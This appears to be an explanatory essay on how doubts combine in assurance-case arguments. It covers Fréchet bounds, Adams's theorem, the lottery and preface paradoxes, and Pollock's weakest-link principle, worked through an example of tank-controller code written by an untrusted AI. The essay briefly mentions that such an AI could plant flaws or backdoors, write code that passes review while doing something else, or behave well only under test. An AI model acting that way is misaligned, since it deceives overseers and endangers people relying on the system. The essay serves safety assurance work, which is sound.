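# How confidence combines in arguments that mix machine-checked proof and human judgement

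## What is an argument tree with mixed steps, and what does confidence in it mean?

An assurance case is a written argument that a system has some critical property, such as safety. The computer scientist John Rushby notes in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015) that such cases are standard for railways and nuclear power in Europe and for some medical devices in the United States. Each has three elements: a claim that the system has the property, evidence about the system and its surroundings, and a structured argument from the evidence to the claim.

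In most such arguments, a computer can verify some steps as it would a mathematical proof, while others are accepted only because an engineer or a panel of engineers finds them convincing. Every step leaves some doubt, and anyone deciding whether to switch the system on needs to know how much doubt the steps together leave about the claim at the top.

### The tank and its controller

Suppose an AI that nobody has any particular reason to trust has written the software that controls a pressure tank. The program reads the sensors and works the valves, and the claim is that it keeps the pressure below a fixed limit. In practice, the claim would have to be more exact. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI that acts in the physical world, calls for a top claim that names the version of the system, its tasks, its operating domain and the criteria for acceptable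 risk. The tank example leaves these details unstated.

The claim is too large to check in one go, so engineers divide it into subclaims, and divide those further where needed, until every branch ends in a proof, a piece of evidence, an assumption or a judgement. The result is called an argument tree, though strictly it need not be a tree, since one subclaim can support two claims. A side claim states that the subclaims are sufficient for the claim above them, along with any conditions this depends on. For the tank, one such condition is that only this program can move the valves.

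In version one of the argument, reviewers read the code and judge that it does what its designers intend. In version two, a machine-checked proof replaces part of this review. A proof needs an exact claim to prove, so version two also includes a formal specification, which states in a formal language what the code must achieve. Someone must then judge whether the specification captures what the designers intend. The doubts below are illustrative, not measured.

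| Part of the argument | Doubt in version one | Doubt in version two |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what its designers intend (human judgement) | 10% | – |
| The code meets the formal specification (machine-checked proof) | – | 0.1% |
| The specification captures the intention (human judgement) | – | 5% |
| The model of the tank fits the real tank (human judgement) | 8% | 8% |
| The hardware runs the code faithfully (human judgement) | 1% | 1% |
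| Side claim: these points suffice (human judgement) | 2% | 2% |

### Proof, judgement and debate

For a machine-checked step, somebody writes a statement in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning, and supplies a proof in the same language. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The specification for the tank might state that, for every starting condition and every inflow the tank model allows, the code's commands keep the modelled pressure below the limit. A proof of this may take a great deal of ingenuity to find but takes none to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a checker at just a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need not understand the proof, but they have to understand those lines and the specification, which can itself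 contain errors.

A human-judged step is accepted because a person or a panel finds it correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), describing their own method for building and assessing such arguments in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat this kind of evidence in two stages. The first records what the reviewers did, for example, that three engineers read the whole program and found no fault. The second states what this means, which is that the code does what its designers intend. Most of the doubt lies in the move from the first to the second, and its size depends on how often the same engineers would have found no fault in a faulty program. They may have been in a hurry or wanted the program to pass. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in favour of what one already believes, as the main human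 weakness in assessing assurance cases.

Debate is a way for a human judge to decide a question that is too large for that judge to assess in full. Two AI systems take opposite sides. One might defend the subclaim that the model fits the tank while the other objects that the model ignores heating by the sun. The defender answers with a smaller claim, the attacker picks out the weakest part of that, and they continue until the judge can settle the remaining dispute alone, such as whether the wall of the tank passed 40 degrees on a certain afternoon. The verdict on this point decides the larger subclaim. In an argument tree, a debated subclaim is still a human-judged step, but the judge faces a narrower question and hears two advocates who may be far more skilled than the judge is. How much confidence the verdict justifies depends on the rules of the debate.

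### Why an untrusted author leads to a mixture

When an established engineering firm writes a controller, reviewers can rely on its record and its wish to stay in business. An AI whose aims are unknown offers neither. Its code may contain an ordinary mistake or a flaw it planted, and its explanation of the code deserves no more trust than the code itself. Testing helps, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testers can miss serious failures, that a saboteur can install a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and that a system may recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

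Under their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, the assurance must hold no matter how the AI arrived at its output. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, in the best case a formal proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In version two of the tank argument, the model of the tank is the world model, and the machine-checked proof is the verifier's guarantee.

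The proof's guarantee holds only relative to the world model. A proof can show that the code meets the specification in the model, but it cannot show that the model matches the steel tank or that the specification captures what people want. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who says that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". The proposal leaves room for human judgement on both questions. Its better grades of world model include one that human domain experts have fully audited, and its better grades of specification include one that an AI assembles from parts that people have audited. A more ambitious grade of world model would come with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. Even then, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, physics alone does not settle whether a given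 molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells which someone has to observe. Someone would also have to observe whether a weld in the tank has corroded.

One objection to the programme is that the world may be too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. The programme's proponents reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty. In their simple example, if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is 100,000, this lower bound is about 90%. They also reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This second reply seems right, but in an argument tree a person still has to supply ε, because no proof does. *The Singapore Consensus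 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this family of approaches as a research area, but also describes world models with formal guarantees as hard to construct.

### What the numbers measure

Confidence in a claim is an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) define them in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. A doubt of 8% about the tank model means that the assessors, having looked at the evidence, think it 92% likely that the model is good enough, not that 8% of such models have failed. These figures are judgements, though Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to reach them by consensus where they can and to inform them with measurements such as a failure-free test run.

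Some specialists distrust such numbers because they suggest a precision that nobody has. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left those worries out. Describing confidence in words can also cause trouble. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, different people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and use them to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. The tank figures are also best used for comparison. Version two replaces a doubt of 10% with doubts of 0.1% and 5%, and that change is more informative than any of the three numbers alone.

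High confidence may also owe little to the evidence presented. In an example with made-up figures, Rushby models a test that passes a correct system 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 33% of the time. This is a poor test, yet a system that passes it has a 99.5% probability of being correct, because the assumed figures gave it about 98.5% before the test. An assessor who reports only the final probability hides how much of it was assumed beforehand.

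The doubts in the tank argument concern what people do not know, rather than chance events in the tank itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. In lecture slides, Rushby uses a coin to show the difference. Someone who knows exactly how likely the coin is to land heads still cannot predict the next toss, and further study will not help. Someone who has just picked up the coin also does not know how likely heads is, but Rushby suggests they can learn this from experiments, facts about how the coin was made and the record of similar coins.

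A relief valve that sticks once in ten thousand operations is an example of uncertainty in the world, while not knowing whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred is uncertainty about the world. Engineers can separate the two by putting the chance inside the claim, as in "the pressure exceeds the limit less than once in a million hours". That claim is either true or false, and an assessor might be 60% confident in it and 99% confident in the weaker claim of less than once in a hundred hours. These percentages measure the assessor's confidence in each claim, not the failure rate.

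A single number cannot distinguish an assessor who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen almost none. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore gives each claim separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one. A partly supported assumption might score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The tank example uses one number per claim, which is cruder but follows the ordinary laws of probability.

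### Why the interior steps are deductive

Doubt can enter an argument tree at the ends of its branches or in the steps between. Many assurance cases allow interior steps in which the subclaims merely make the claim above them likely. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks for deductive steps instead. If the side claim and all the subclaims are true, the claim above them has to be true:

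(side claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ) → claim

Suppose engineers argue that the tank is safe because they have dealt with overfilling, overheating and a blocked outlet. This step is only suggestive, because there may be a fourth hazard, or two of the three may occur together. It becomes deductive once the engineers add a side claim that these are all the hazards and that they have considered them both singly and in combination. The doubt is as large as before, but it is now about an explicit claim. Under this convention, doubts "have nowhere to hide", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it. A critic can attack the side claim, and the engineers must support it with evidence, such as the record of a thorough hazard analysis.

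Rushby gives two reasons for insisting on deductive steps. First, real assurance cases are too big to take in whole, so people have to check them one step at a time. An admitted gap in a step is either insignificant, in which case the engineers could have called the step deductive, or filled by something elsewhere in the case, in which case nobody can check the step by itself. Second, any suggestive step would become deductive if one added the right missing premise. If the engineers know anything about that premise, they ought to write it down. If they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt its absence creates.

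This last argument also counts against side claims. "Nothing is missing" is a statement about the same unknown premise, so the 2% in the tank example is no easier to justify than the size of the gap would have been. The convention only gives the number a definite place and obliges somebody to defend it. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to saying this when they let engineers, early in a project, attach a "something missing here" side claim with no evidence under it, as a standing reminder that the step is imperfect.

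One objection is that strictly deductive steps are very hard to write. Rushby replies that assurance may simply be that hard, and that engineers can choose intermediate subclaims that make the argument manageable, as mathematicians choose lemmas. Sometimes a computer can check an interior step. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), for example, uses pure logic to derive the claim that one event always precedes another from two subclaims about a third event in between. The tank's top step combines claims about code, hardware and steel, so it isn't pure logic and people have to judge it.

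### A sound argument and a true claim

An argument with deductive steps is sound when everything it starts from is true, including the side claims. A sound argument guarantees its conclusion, but the conclusion can also be true for reasons outside the argument. The probability that the argument is sound can therefore be lower than the probability that its conclusion is true.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the relation for reports on catastrophic risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

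P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report can offer only the first factor, P(X | A). Suppose it gives one in a billion, while a reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is a modest estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones, and a flawed argument may never be retracted.

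The tank argument corresponds to a report that declares the catastrophe impossible, since a sound deductive argument leaves no room for the claim to be false. Setting P(claim | sound) to one gives

P(claim) = P(sound) + P(not sound) × P(claim | not sound).

Suppose an assessor gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, and thinks that the pressure would stay below the limit in half the cases where the argument is unsound. Confidence in the claim is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If the assessor thinks the pressure would never stay below the limit in those cases, it is 80%. Confidence in the claim can never be lower than confidence in the argument, because the claim can be false only if the argument is unsound.

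Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation in an argument. They require theories and models to be adequate rather than correct. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false in detail but good enough for most engineering. Likewise, the tank model has to predict peak pressure closely enough but may be wrong about much else. Even if the model is inadequate, the tank may be safe, because the real pressure may rise more slowly than the model predicts. Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it fails is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark a claim with a false subclaim as unsupported rather than false.

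Trees designed differently do allow this inference. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for checking the work of AI agents, splits a claim only into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, it splits a coding agent's claim to have fixed a program into the claims that the reported bug is gone and that the agent has introduced no new defects. If either is false, so is the original claim. The tank's subclaims are together sufficient but not necessary, because a program that departs from its designers' intention may still happen to keep the pressure down.

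P(claim | not sound), the probability that the claim is true even though the argument is not sound, is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A fairly high figure is reasonable for code from a trusted firm, because many of the mistakes that reviewers miss don't affect the pressure. But if an untrusted AI wrote the code, the argument may fail because the AI designed the code to pass review while doing something else, and then the tank is probably not safe. A cautious assessor will set P(claim | not sound) to zero and use the probability that the argument is sound as the confidence in the claim. That figure is a lower bound whatever the AI intended.

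## How do doubts about the parts combine into doubt about the whole?

Confidence in the tank argument is the probability that its subclaims and its side claim are all true, but the assessors have given only a separate probability for each. From these we can calculate only a range for the joint probability.

### Lower bound, product and upper limit

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each describing one way the code, the tank and the hardware might really be, for all the assessors know. In version one, a doubt of 10% about the code means that the code departs from its designers' intention in 100 of these scenarios. The tank model is inadequate in 80, the hardware runs the code wrongly in 10, and the side claim is false in 20. These add up to 210, so at most 210 scenarios have a fault. The number is lower if some scenarios have more than one fault, because the sum counts those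 more than once. At least 790 scenarios therefore have no fault, and confidence in the argument is at least 79%.

Doubt about a conjunction, a statement that several things are all true, is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts. This limit holds however the faults in the parts are related. The doubt equals the sum when no two faults ever occur together, and the limit is uninformative once the sum reaches 100%.

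The same scenarios also give an upper limit on confidence in the argument. The code is faulty in 100 of them, so at most 900 are free of faults, and confidence is at most 90%. In general, confidence in a conjunction cannot exceed confidence in its least certain part. Confidence reaches this limit only if every other fault falls within the 100 scenarios where the code is faulty.

If the parts are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. For version one, this is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 80.3%.

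For parts with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the lower and upper limits are

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all parts true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. Nobody can tighten them without knowing something about how the faults are related, because for any set of confidences, each bound is reached by some pattern of faults.

| Rule | What it assumes | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|---|
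| Sum of doubts (lower bound) | Nothing; exact if no two parts fail together | 79% | 83.9% |
| Product | The parts are independent | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| Weakest-link limit (upper bound) | Nothing; exact if the other parts fail only when the least certain part does | 90% | 92% |

The sum of doubts and the product give similar confidence when the doubts are small. With n parts, each with doubt d, the product is (1 − d)ⁿ, which equals the sum-of-doubts result, 1 − nd, plus terms that hardly matter when nd is small. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) tabulates the two rules for arguments of different sizes. For five subclaims and a side claim, all at 99%, both rules give 94%. With all six at 90%, the product is 53% and the sum of doubts guarantees only 40%.

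When the doubts are larger, the range may be too wide to help. In their later report, Bloomfield and Rushby re-examine an argument that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. The argument depends on monitoring detecting any new kind of cyber attack within a day, staff updating the safety case within five days of detection, and the system being offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The original assessors put these at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is 48%, and the product of the three figures is 21.8%.

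In this example, the product doesn't depend on independence. The chain rule of probability holds for any two statements:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The 81% is already the assessors' confidence that staff will update the case in time, given that monitoring has detected the attack, and the 56% is conditional on both earlier stages having worked. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these gives the joint probability exactly.

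In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that this is true of sound assurance cases generally. They reasoned that all the claims in such a case must be true, so assessors who judge one part implicitly assume that the others hold. Some careful assessors may do this, but a person asked how well a model fits a tank need not have assumed anything about the specification. It is safer to ask directly how likely the model is to fit, supposing that the specification captures the intention.

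### What the proof gains for the tank

Version two scores higher under every rule, by 4.9 points on the sum of doubts, 4.4 on the product and 2 on the weakest-link limit. But the two ranges overlap. If we know nothing about how the faults are related, version one could be up to 90% likely to be sound and version two as little as 83.9%. To rank the versions, we must also assume that faults overlap to a similar degree in both, which seems reasonable here because three of the parts are the same.

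Improving the proof further would achieve almost nothing. If the engineers removed the last 0.1% of doubt about it, one scenario in 1,000 would change. The lower bound would rise from 83.9% to 84.0% and the product from 84.7% to 84.8%. The upper limit would stay at 92%, because the tank model now sets it. Halving the doubt about the tank model would raise the lower bound to 87.9% and the upper limit to 95%.

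### When parts share a cause

Subclaims that look separate may depend on the same thing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software tasks that must not interfere with one another. Engineers might divide this requirement into a subclaim about time (no task can take another's turn on the processor) and a subclaim about space (no task can write to another's memory). These are logically different, but the kernel at the core of the operating system may enforce both, so a bug there could make both false.

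In version two of the tank argument, the doubt is 5% for the specification and 8% for the tank model. Suppose that 3 points of each are the same doubt. The people who wrote the specification and the people who built the model may all have misread one drawing and taken the relief valve to be larger than it is. Out of 1,000 scenarios, the specification is then wrong in 50 and the model in 80, but 30 of these are the same scenarios. Simple addition counts those 30 twice. The exact formula subtracts the overlap:

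P(A or B false) = P(A false) + P(B false) − P(both false).

Doubt about the pair is therefore at most 5 + 8 − 3 = 10%, instead of 13%. It could be lower because the remaining faults may also overlap. If those faults are independent once the misreading is ruled out, doubt about the pair is 9.9%. If the two subclaims were fully independent, it would be 12.6%.

The lower bound for the whole argument rises from 83.9% to 86.9%, although nobody has improved the tank or its software. When an argument needs all its parts, a mistake that falsifies two of them does no more damage than a mistake that falsifies one, since either is enough to make the argument unsound. Shared causes therefore soften the loss of confidence. (They have the opposite effect when two lines of support are meant to back each other up.)

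This calculation assumes that the 5% and the 8% already allow for the misread drawing. If the assessors had not considered it, discovering it would raise those doubts to 8% and 11%, and doubt about the pair could reach 16%. Before subtracting an overlap, assessors should check that both figures include it.

A fault in one part can also make a fault in another less likely. Suppose only one reviewer understands pressure vessels, and nobody remembers whether she checked the specification or the model. Evidence that one review was good is then evidence that the other was poor, so the two faults coincide less often than they would if they were independent. Confidence that both parts are sound falls below the product of the separate confidences, towards the figure given by adding the doubts. An assessor who suspects this kind of dependence, or cannot tell what kind there is, should add the doubts.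 For the tank, this lowers confidence by less than one and a half points in either version.

A subclaim that supports two claims is an extreme case of a shared cause. If engineers add up doubts level by level through the tree, they count the doubt about that subclaim once on each branch. The resulting bound on confidence is still valid but lower than it needs to be. They can avoid this by listing every separate assumption, judgement, proof and side claim in the tree and counting each once.

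### Adams's theorem

Logicians arrived at the sum of doubts by asking how improbable the conclusion of a valid argument can be. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) uses the term uncertainty for doubt and starts from the theorem that the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The theorem is usually named after Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing it in 1966. It holds because a valid argument's conclusion can be false only in scenarios where at least one premise is false, and the total probability of those scenarios is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

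For the tank, the theorem bounds doubt about the claim itself, that the pressure stays below the limit. This doubt is at most 21% in version one and 16.1% in version two. The weakest-link limit does not apply to the claim in the same way, because the claim may be true even if the argument is unsound.

Adams and Levine also show when the worst case is possible. They call a premise essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it. If the premises are consistent and every one is essential, some assignment of probabilities makes the uncertainty of the conclusion equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to one if the sum is larger. With 100 essential premises at 1% doubt each, logic alone therefore allows the conclusion to be certainly false. With three or four premises that are each very probable, the conclusion can't be that uncertain. The tank argument, which has four or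 five parts, is close to this second case, but a real assurance case may have hundreds of parts.

The sum should include only the premises that the conclusion needs. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, someone ranks items after comparing every pair. Ten items require 45 comparisons, but the ranking follows from the nine between neighbours. If the doubt about each comparison is 1%, the doubt about the ranking is at most 9%, not 45%. Even 9% seems too high to Adams and Levine, because the other 36 comparisons all agree with the ranking but do not lower the bound.

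Adams and Levine explain that the worst case requires the premises to depend on one another in extreme ways. People usually think of premises as separately acquired pieces of information, where an error in one is no reason to suspect the others. If the premises are in fact independent in this way, the conclusion may be much safer than the bound suggests. But Adams and Levine treat independence as an empirical assumption. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its conclusion follows logically from its premises but is probable only because of this assumption. An assessor who multiplies confidences to get a better figure than the sum of doubts is relying on such an assumption, and should support it like any other claim in the tree.

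### Accepting each step and accepting them all

Reviewers seldom calculate with probabilities. More often, a panel accepts a step if it is confident enough, and everyone then treats the step as settled. Teng's *When adjunction fails* uses the term "practical certainty" for accepting statements whose chance of error is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the panel for the tank requires 90% confidence in each part. Every part of version two passes, since even the tank model has 92%. But if the parts are independent, confidence that all five are true is 84.7%, so the argument as a whole falls below 90%. The panel could use the sum of doubts to guarantee 90% for the whole only by limiting total doubt to 10 points, or 2 points per part if divided equally.

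The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is one of two paradoxes through which philosophers know this problem. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, which is surely high enough to accept that it will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. If accepting two statements always entitles a person to accept their conjunction, that person must accept that no ticket will win, which is false. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) recounts that Kyburg concluded this conjunction principle must be rejected or at least qualified, and that he called the habit of insisting on it everywhere "conjunctivitis".

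The lottery is the worst case for the sum of doubts. The million doubts of one in a million add up to exactly one, and because no two tickets can both win, the doubt about the whole equals that sum. Confidence that every ticket will lose is therefore zero, the lower bound. Wrongly assuming independence would give about 37%, and using the confidence of the weakest part would give 99.9999%.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) had described a more everyday case. An author has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. Readers have found errors in all the author's earlier books, so the preface admits that this one must contain errors too. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that a set of beliefs may be irrational even though every belief in it is rational. He noted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have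 to change some belief to hold a rational set.

An engineer who signs off a long assurance case is in much the same position as this author. If the case has 300 steps and each carries a doubt of 1%, the doubts add up to three, which is the expected number of false steps whether or not the steps are independent. The engineer may be right both to sign every step and to believe that some of them are wrong. Dependence affects whether the errors are scattered over almost all cases of this kind or concentrated in a few very bad ones. If they are concentrated, the chance that a given case has no errors could be as high as 99%.

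Giving up conjunction altogether would make it impossible to combine the steps of an argument. In the 2012 article, Makinson suggests treating it as a "lossy" rule, like a method of compressing images that discards a little detail each time. The improbability of a conjunction of two statements is at most the sum of their improbabilities, so each use of the rule can lower confidence only by a limited amount. The rule can be used a few times if the starting premises are much more probable than the conclusion needs to be. Makinson contrasts this with a quick and dirty practice that treats every accepted statement as certain until something overturns it. This saves bookkeeping but allows the lottery paradox to arise. A review that records only "passed" against each step has the same weakness, because it leaves no record of the remaining doubts to add up later.

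Makinson also considers how the preface's author could deal with the inconsistency. Deleting the admission of error would ignore experience, and cutting every doubtful statement would leave a very short book. The author can go on checking sources, but each round takes time and finds fewer mistakes. Makinson therefore thinks it reasonable to tolerate the inconsistency when there are many statements and removing it would take a lot of effort. This is sensible advice for a book, but an undetected error about a pressure tank may do harm that far outweighs the time spent on another round of checking, so the engineers should be slower to stop.

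### Pollock's weakest-link principle

The philosopher John Pollock rejected the idea that doubts accumulate in this way. His *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) sets out a theory for an artificial reasoner, OSCAR, which draws conclusions that later information may overturn. Under his weakest-link principle, a deductive argument gives its conclusion the same degree of justification as its least justified premise. If every premise has a degree of 0.99, so does the conclusion, however many premises there are. If some steps give good reasons for a conclusion without proving it, the conclusion's degree is the minimum of the premises' degrees and the strengths of those reasons. Pollock's degrees of justification are not probabilities, so his principle differs from the weakest-link limit, under which the minimum is only an upper bound on the conclusion's probability.

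Pollock's main reason is that people rely on long deductions all the time. An engineer designing a bridge will use a hundred independent measurements to work out the size of a girder. If each is 99% probable, the probability that all are correct is only about 37%, so on the probabilistic view the engineer could never be justified in using them together. Pollock thinks this conflicts with how people reason, and concludes that the probabilistic view is wrong. If deduction always leads from justified beliefs to justified beliefs, then adding premises cannot by itself weaken a conclusion, and the conclusion must be at least as justified as its weakest premise.

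The bridge example supports Pollock less than it seems to, because the engineer does not need all hundred measurements to be exactly right. Small errors partly cancel, and the design includes a margin of safety. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because that depends on every report, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, because that does not depend on any particular report. The claim that the girder is strong enough is like the second conclusion. If the bridge would collapse unless all hundred measurements were correct, a careful engineer would not be content with 99% confidence in each.

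Pollock's treatment of a lottery with a million tickets and one winner shows how far his weakest-link principle departs from probability. He denies that anyone is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose. There is a strong argument that ticket 1 will lose, but there is also an argument that it will win, since one ticket must win and each of the others will lose. By the weakest-link principle, the second argument is as strong as its weakest premise, which makes it as strong as the first, so the two cancel out. In terms of probability, the second argument is almost worthless, because the chance that all 999,999 other tickets will lose is one in a million.

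Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, argues that the reasoning this solution uses to remove justification from every belief about a lottery ticket threatens to do the same to every statement in the author's book. Pollock tries to block this by arguing that if all the other tickets lose, the remaining one must win, whereas if all the other statements in a book are true, the remaining one is probably true as well. But Lasonen-Aarnio shows that, on his answer, a person may justifiably believe that a ticket will lose in some types of lottery but not in others where the ticket is at least as likely to lose. Spohn, in *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, objects more generally that Pollock's theory cannot justify its basic rules of inference theoretically.

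Lasonen-Aarnio finds difficulties on the probabilistic side too. A theory that calculates the justification of a conclusion only from the justification of its premises does not take into account how those premises are related. It may multiply by default, which can give the wrong answer. Snow and freezing temperatures tend to occur together, so someone with good reason to expect each should be more confident that both will occur than the product implies. The strength of an argument can also differ from the probability of its conclusion. Someone who is 90% sure that it is raining can infer that it is either raining or not raining. The premise gives this conclusion only 90% support, yet the conclusion is certain. These are problems for anyone who uses one number as both the strength of an argument and a probability. They do not affect the Fréchet bounds, which concern only probabilities and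 assume nothing about dependence.

Probability is the more useful measure for a decision about the tank, because the risk of error can grow as the argument relies on more uncertain premises, even if they are all equally well justified. Pollock's principle may still suit a reasoner that has to decide quickly which beliefs to work with, and he points out that it makes an argument's strength simple to compute.

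Taking the minimum as an estimate of the probability is defensible in two situations. The first is when the faults are nested, so that whatever falsifies the stronger parts also falsifies the weakest. For example, three subclaims about pressure readings might all depend on the calibration of a single gauge. If nothing else could make them false, confidence in all three together equals confidence in the calibration. The second is when one doubt is much larger than the rest combined, because the choice of rule then hardly matters. With doubts of 30%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the minimum is 70%, and summing the doubts gives a lower bound of 69.8%. The tank argument fits neither situation, because a hardware fault has little to do with a mismatch between the model and the actual tank, and the doubt about the tank model in version two is slightly smaller than the other doubts combined. The minimum for that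 version, 92%, is therefore the most optimistic figure that the separate judgements allow.

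## Does splitting a claim into parts always lower confidence?

Whether we add the doubts or multiply the confidences, each extra subclaim that carries any doubt lowers confidence in the whole claim. An argument about the tank with thirty careful steps may therefore end with a lower figure than one with five careless steps.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they applied both rules to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The case is an inability argument, which tries to show that the system lacks the ability to cause a given harm, here the misuse of AI in cyber attacks. They scored the claim from the previous section that the system will be offline within a week of a new kind of attack. The sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0, and the product gives 21.8%. The confidences behind these results (48%,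 81% and 56%) are each the product of two assumed values, not estimates for a real system. The 48%, for example, comes from 0.6 for what the evidence shows about detection and 0.8 for the side claim attached to it. Barrett and colleagues include another side claim at 80%, which lowers the product to about 17%.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the fragment. It contains seven assumed values, three for evidence and four for side claims, and each must be about 99.3%, whichever rule the assessors use. If engineers could prove one of them beyond doubt, the other six would still have to be just under 99.2%. The whole safety case is much larger than this fragment. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events.

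### A split by itself changes nothing

Suppose the tank's program has ten operating modes, and an assessor is 95% confident that it works correctly in all of them. The engineers replace this claim with ten subclaims, one for each mode. The subclaims are all true exactly when the original claim is true, so the assessor must also be 95% confident that all ten are true. If the modes are independent, the assessor should be about 99.5% confident in each subclaim.

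The figure falls only if the assessor gives each mode a customary 95%. Multiplying the ten figures then gives 60%, and adding up the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of only 50%. The assessor has now given two incompatible answers, and either could be wrong. Going through the modes one at a time may have revealed failures the assessor had overlooked, in which case the original 95% was too high. But one mode is also easier to check than ten, so 95% may be too low for each.

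Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough cases tend to score lower for this reason. They report that Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the overall result by hand to give credit for smaller and better-justified steps. Raising the figures for the individual steps would be better, because a reviewer can dispute each one.

### Different rules for different splits

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule for general use. They object that both rules always give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, and that the results are "largely indifferent to its shape". Their logical assessment still requires every subclaim to be true. To calculate confidence, they now choose a rule according to why the engineers divided the claim. They consider all the ways the claim might be false, which they call concerns, and estimate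 what share of these the subclaims rule out.

The partitioned rule is for subclaims about separate situations. Each subclaim has a confidence cᵢ within its own situation and a weight wᵢ, which is that situation's share of the total risk. The weights add up to one, and confidence in the claim above is the weighted average:

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers divide a safety claim by hazard. Two hazards need three subclaims, because both may occur together. If 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, then confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the respective subclaims give a weighted average of 90.5%. The assessors multiply this by their confidence in the side claim that the three situations cover every case without overlapping. If that confidence is 99%, the result is 89.6%.

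The cumulative rule applies to subclaims that build on one another. It is the chain rule from the previous section. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to conclude that the 21.8% figure is exact for taking the AI system offline, because the later subclaims are already worded conditionally.

However, a subclaim can describe what staff do after a detection without its probability being conditional on monitoring detecting every attack in time. Barrett and colleagues did not assume their values on that condition, and they point out that monitoring, revision and removal may share a budget and a team. If so, good monitoring is evidence that revision and removal are good too, and confidence in all three together should be higher than 21.8%.

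The containment rule takes the highest of the confidences. If two reviewers examine the same program and the second notices only faults that the first would also notice, the second review adds nothing, and confidence stays at the level the first justifies. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule except as a cautious estimate when engineers offer several lines of support but cannot show that the lines are independent. Independent lines would justify more confidence than the best of them alone. The maximum is appropriate only if each subclaim would be enough without the others. If the claim needs all of them, the weakest-link limit applies instead.

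### What one proof adds
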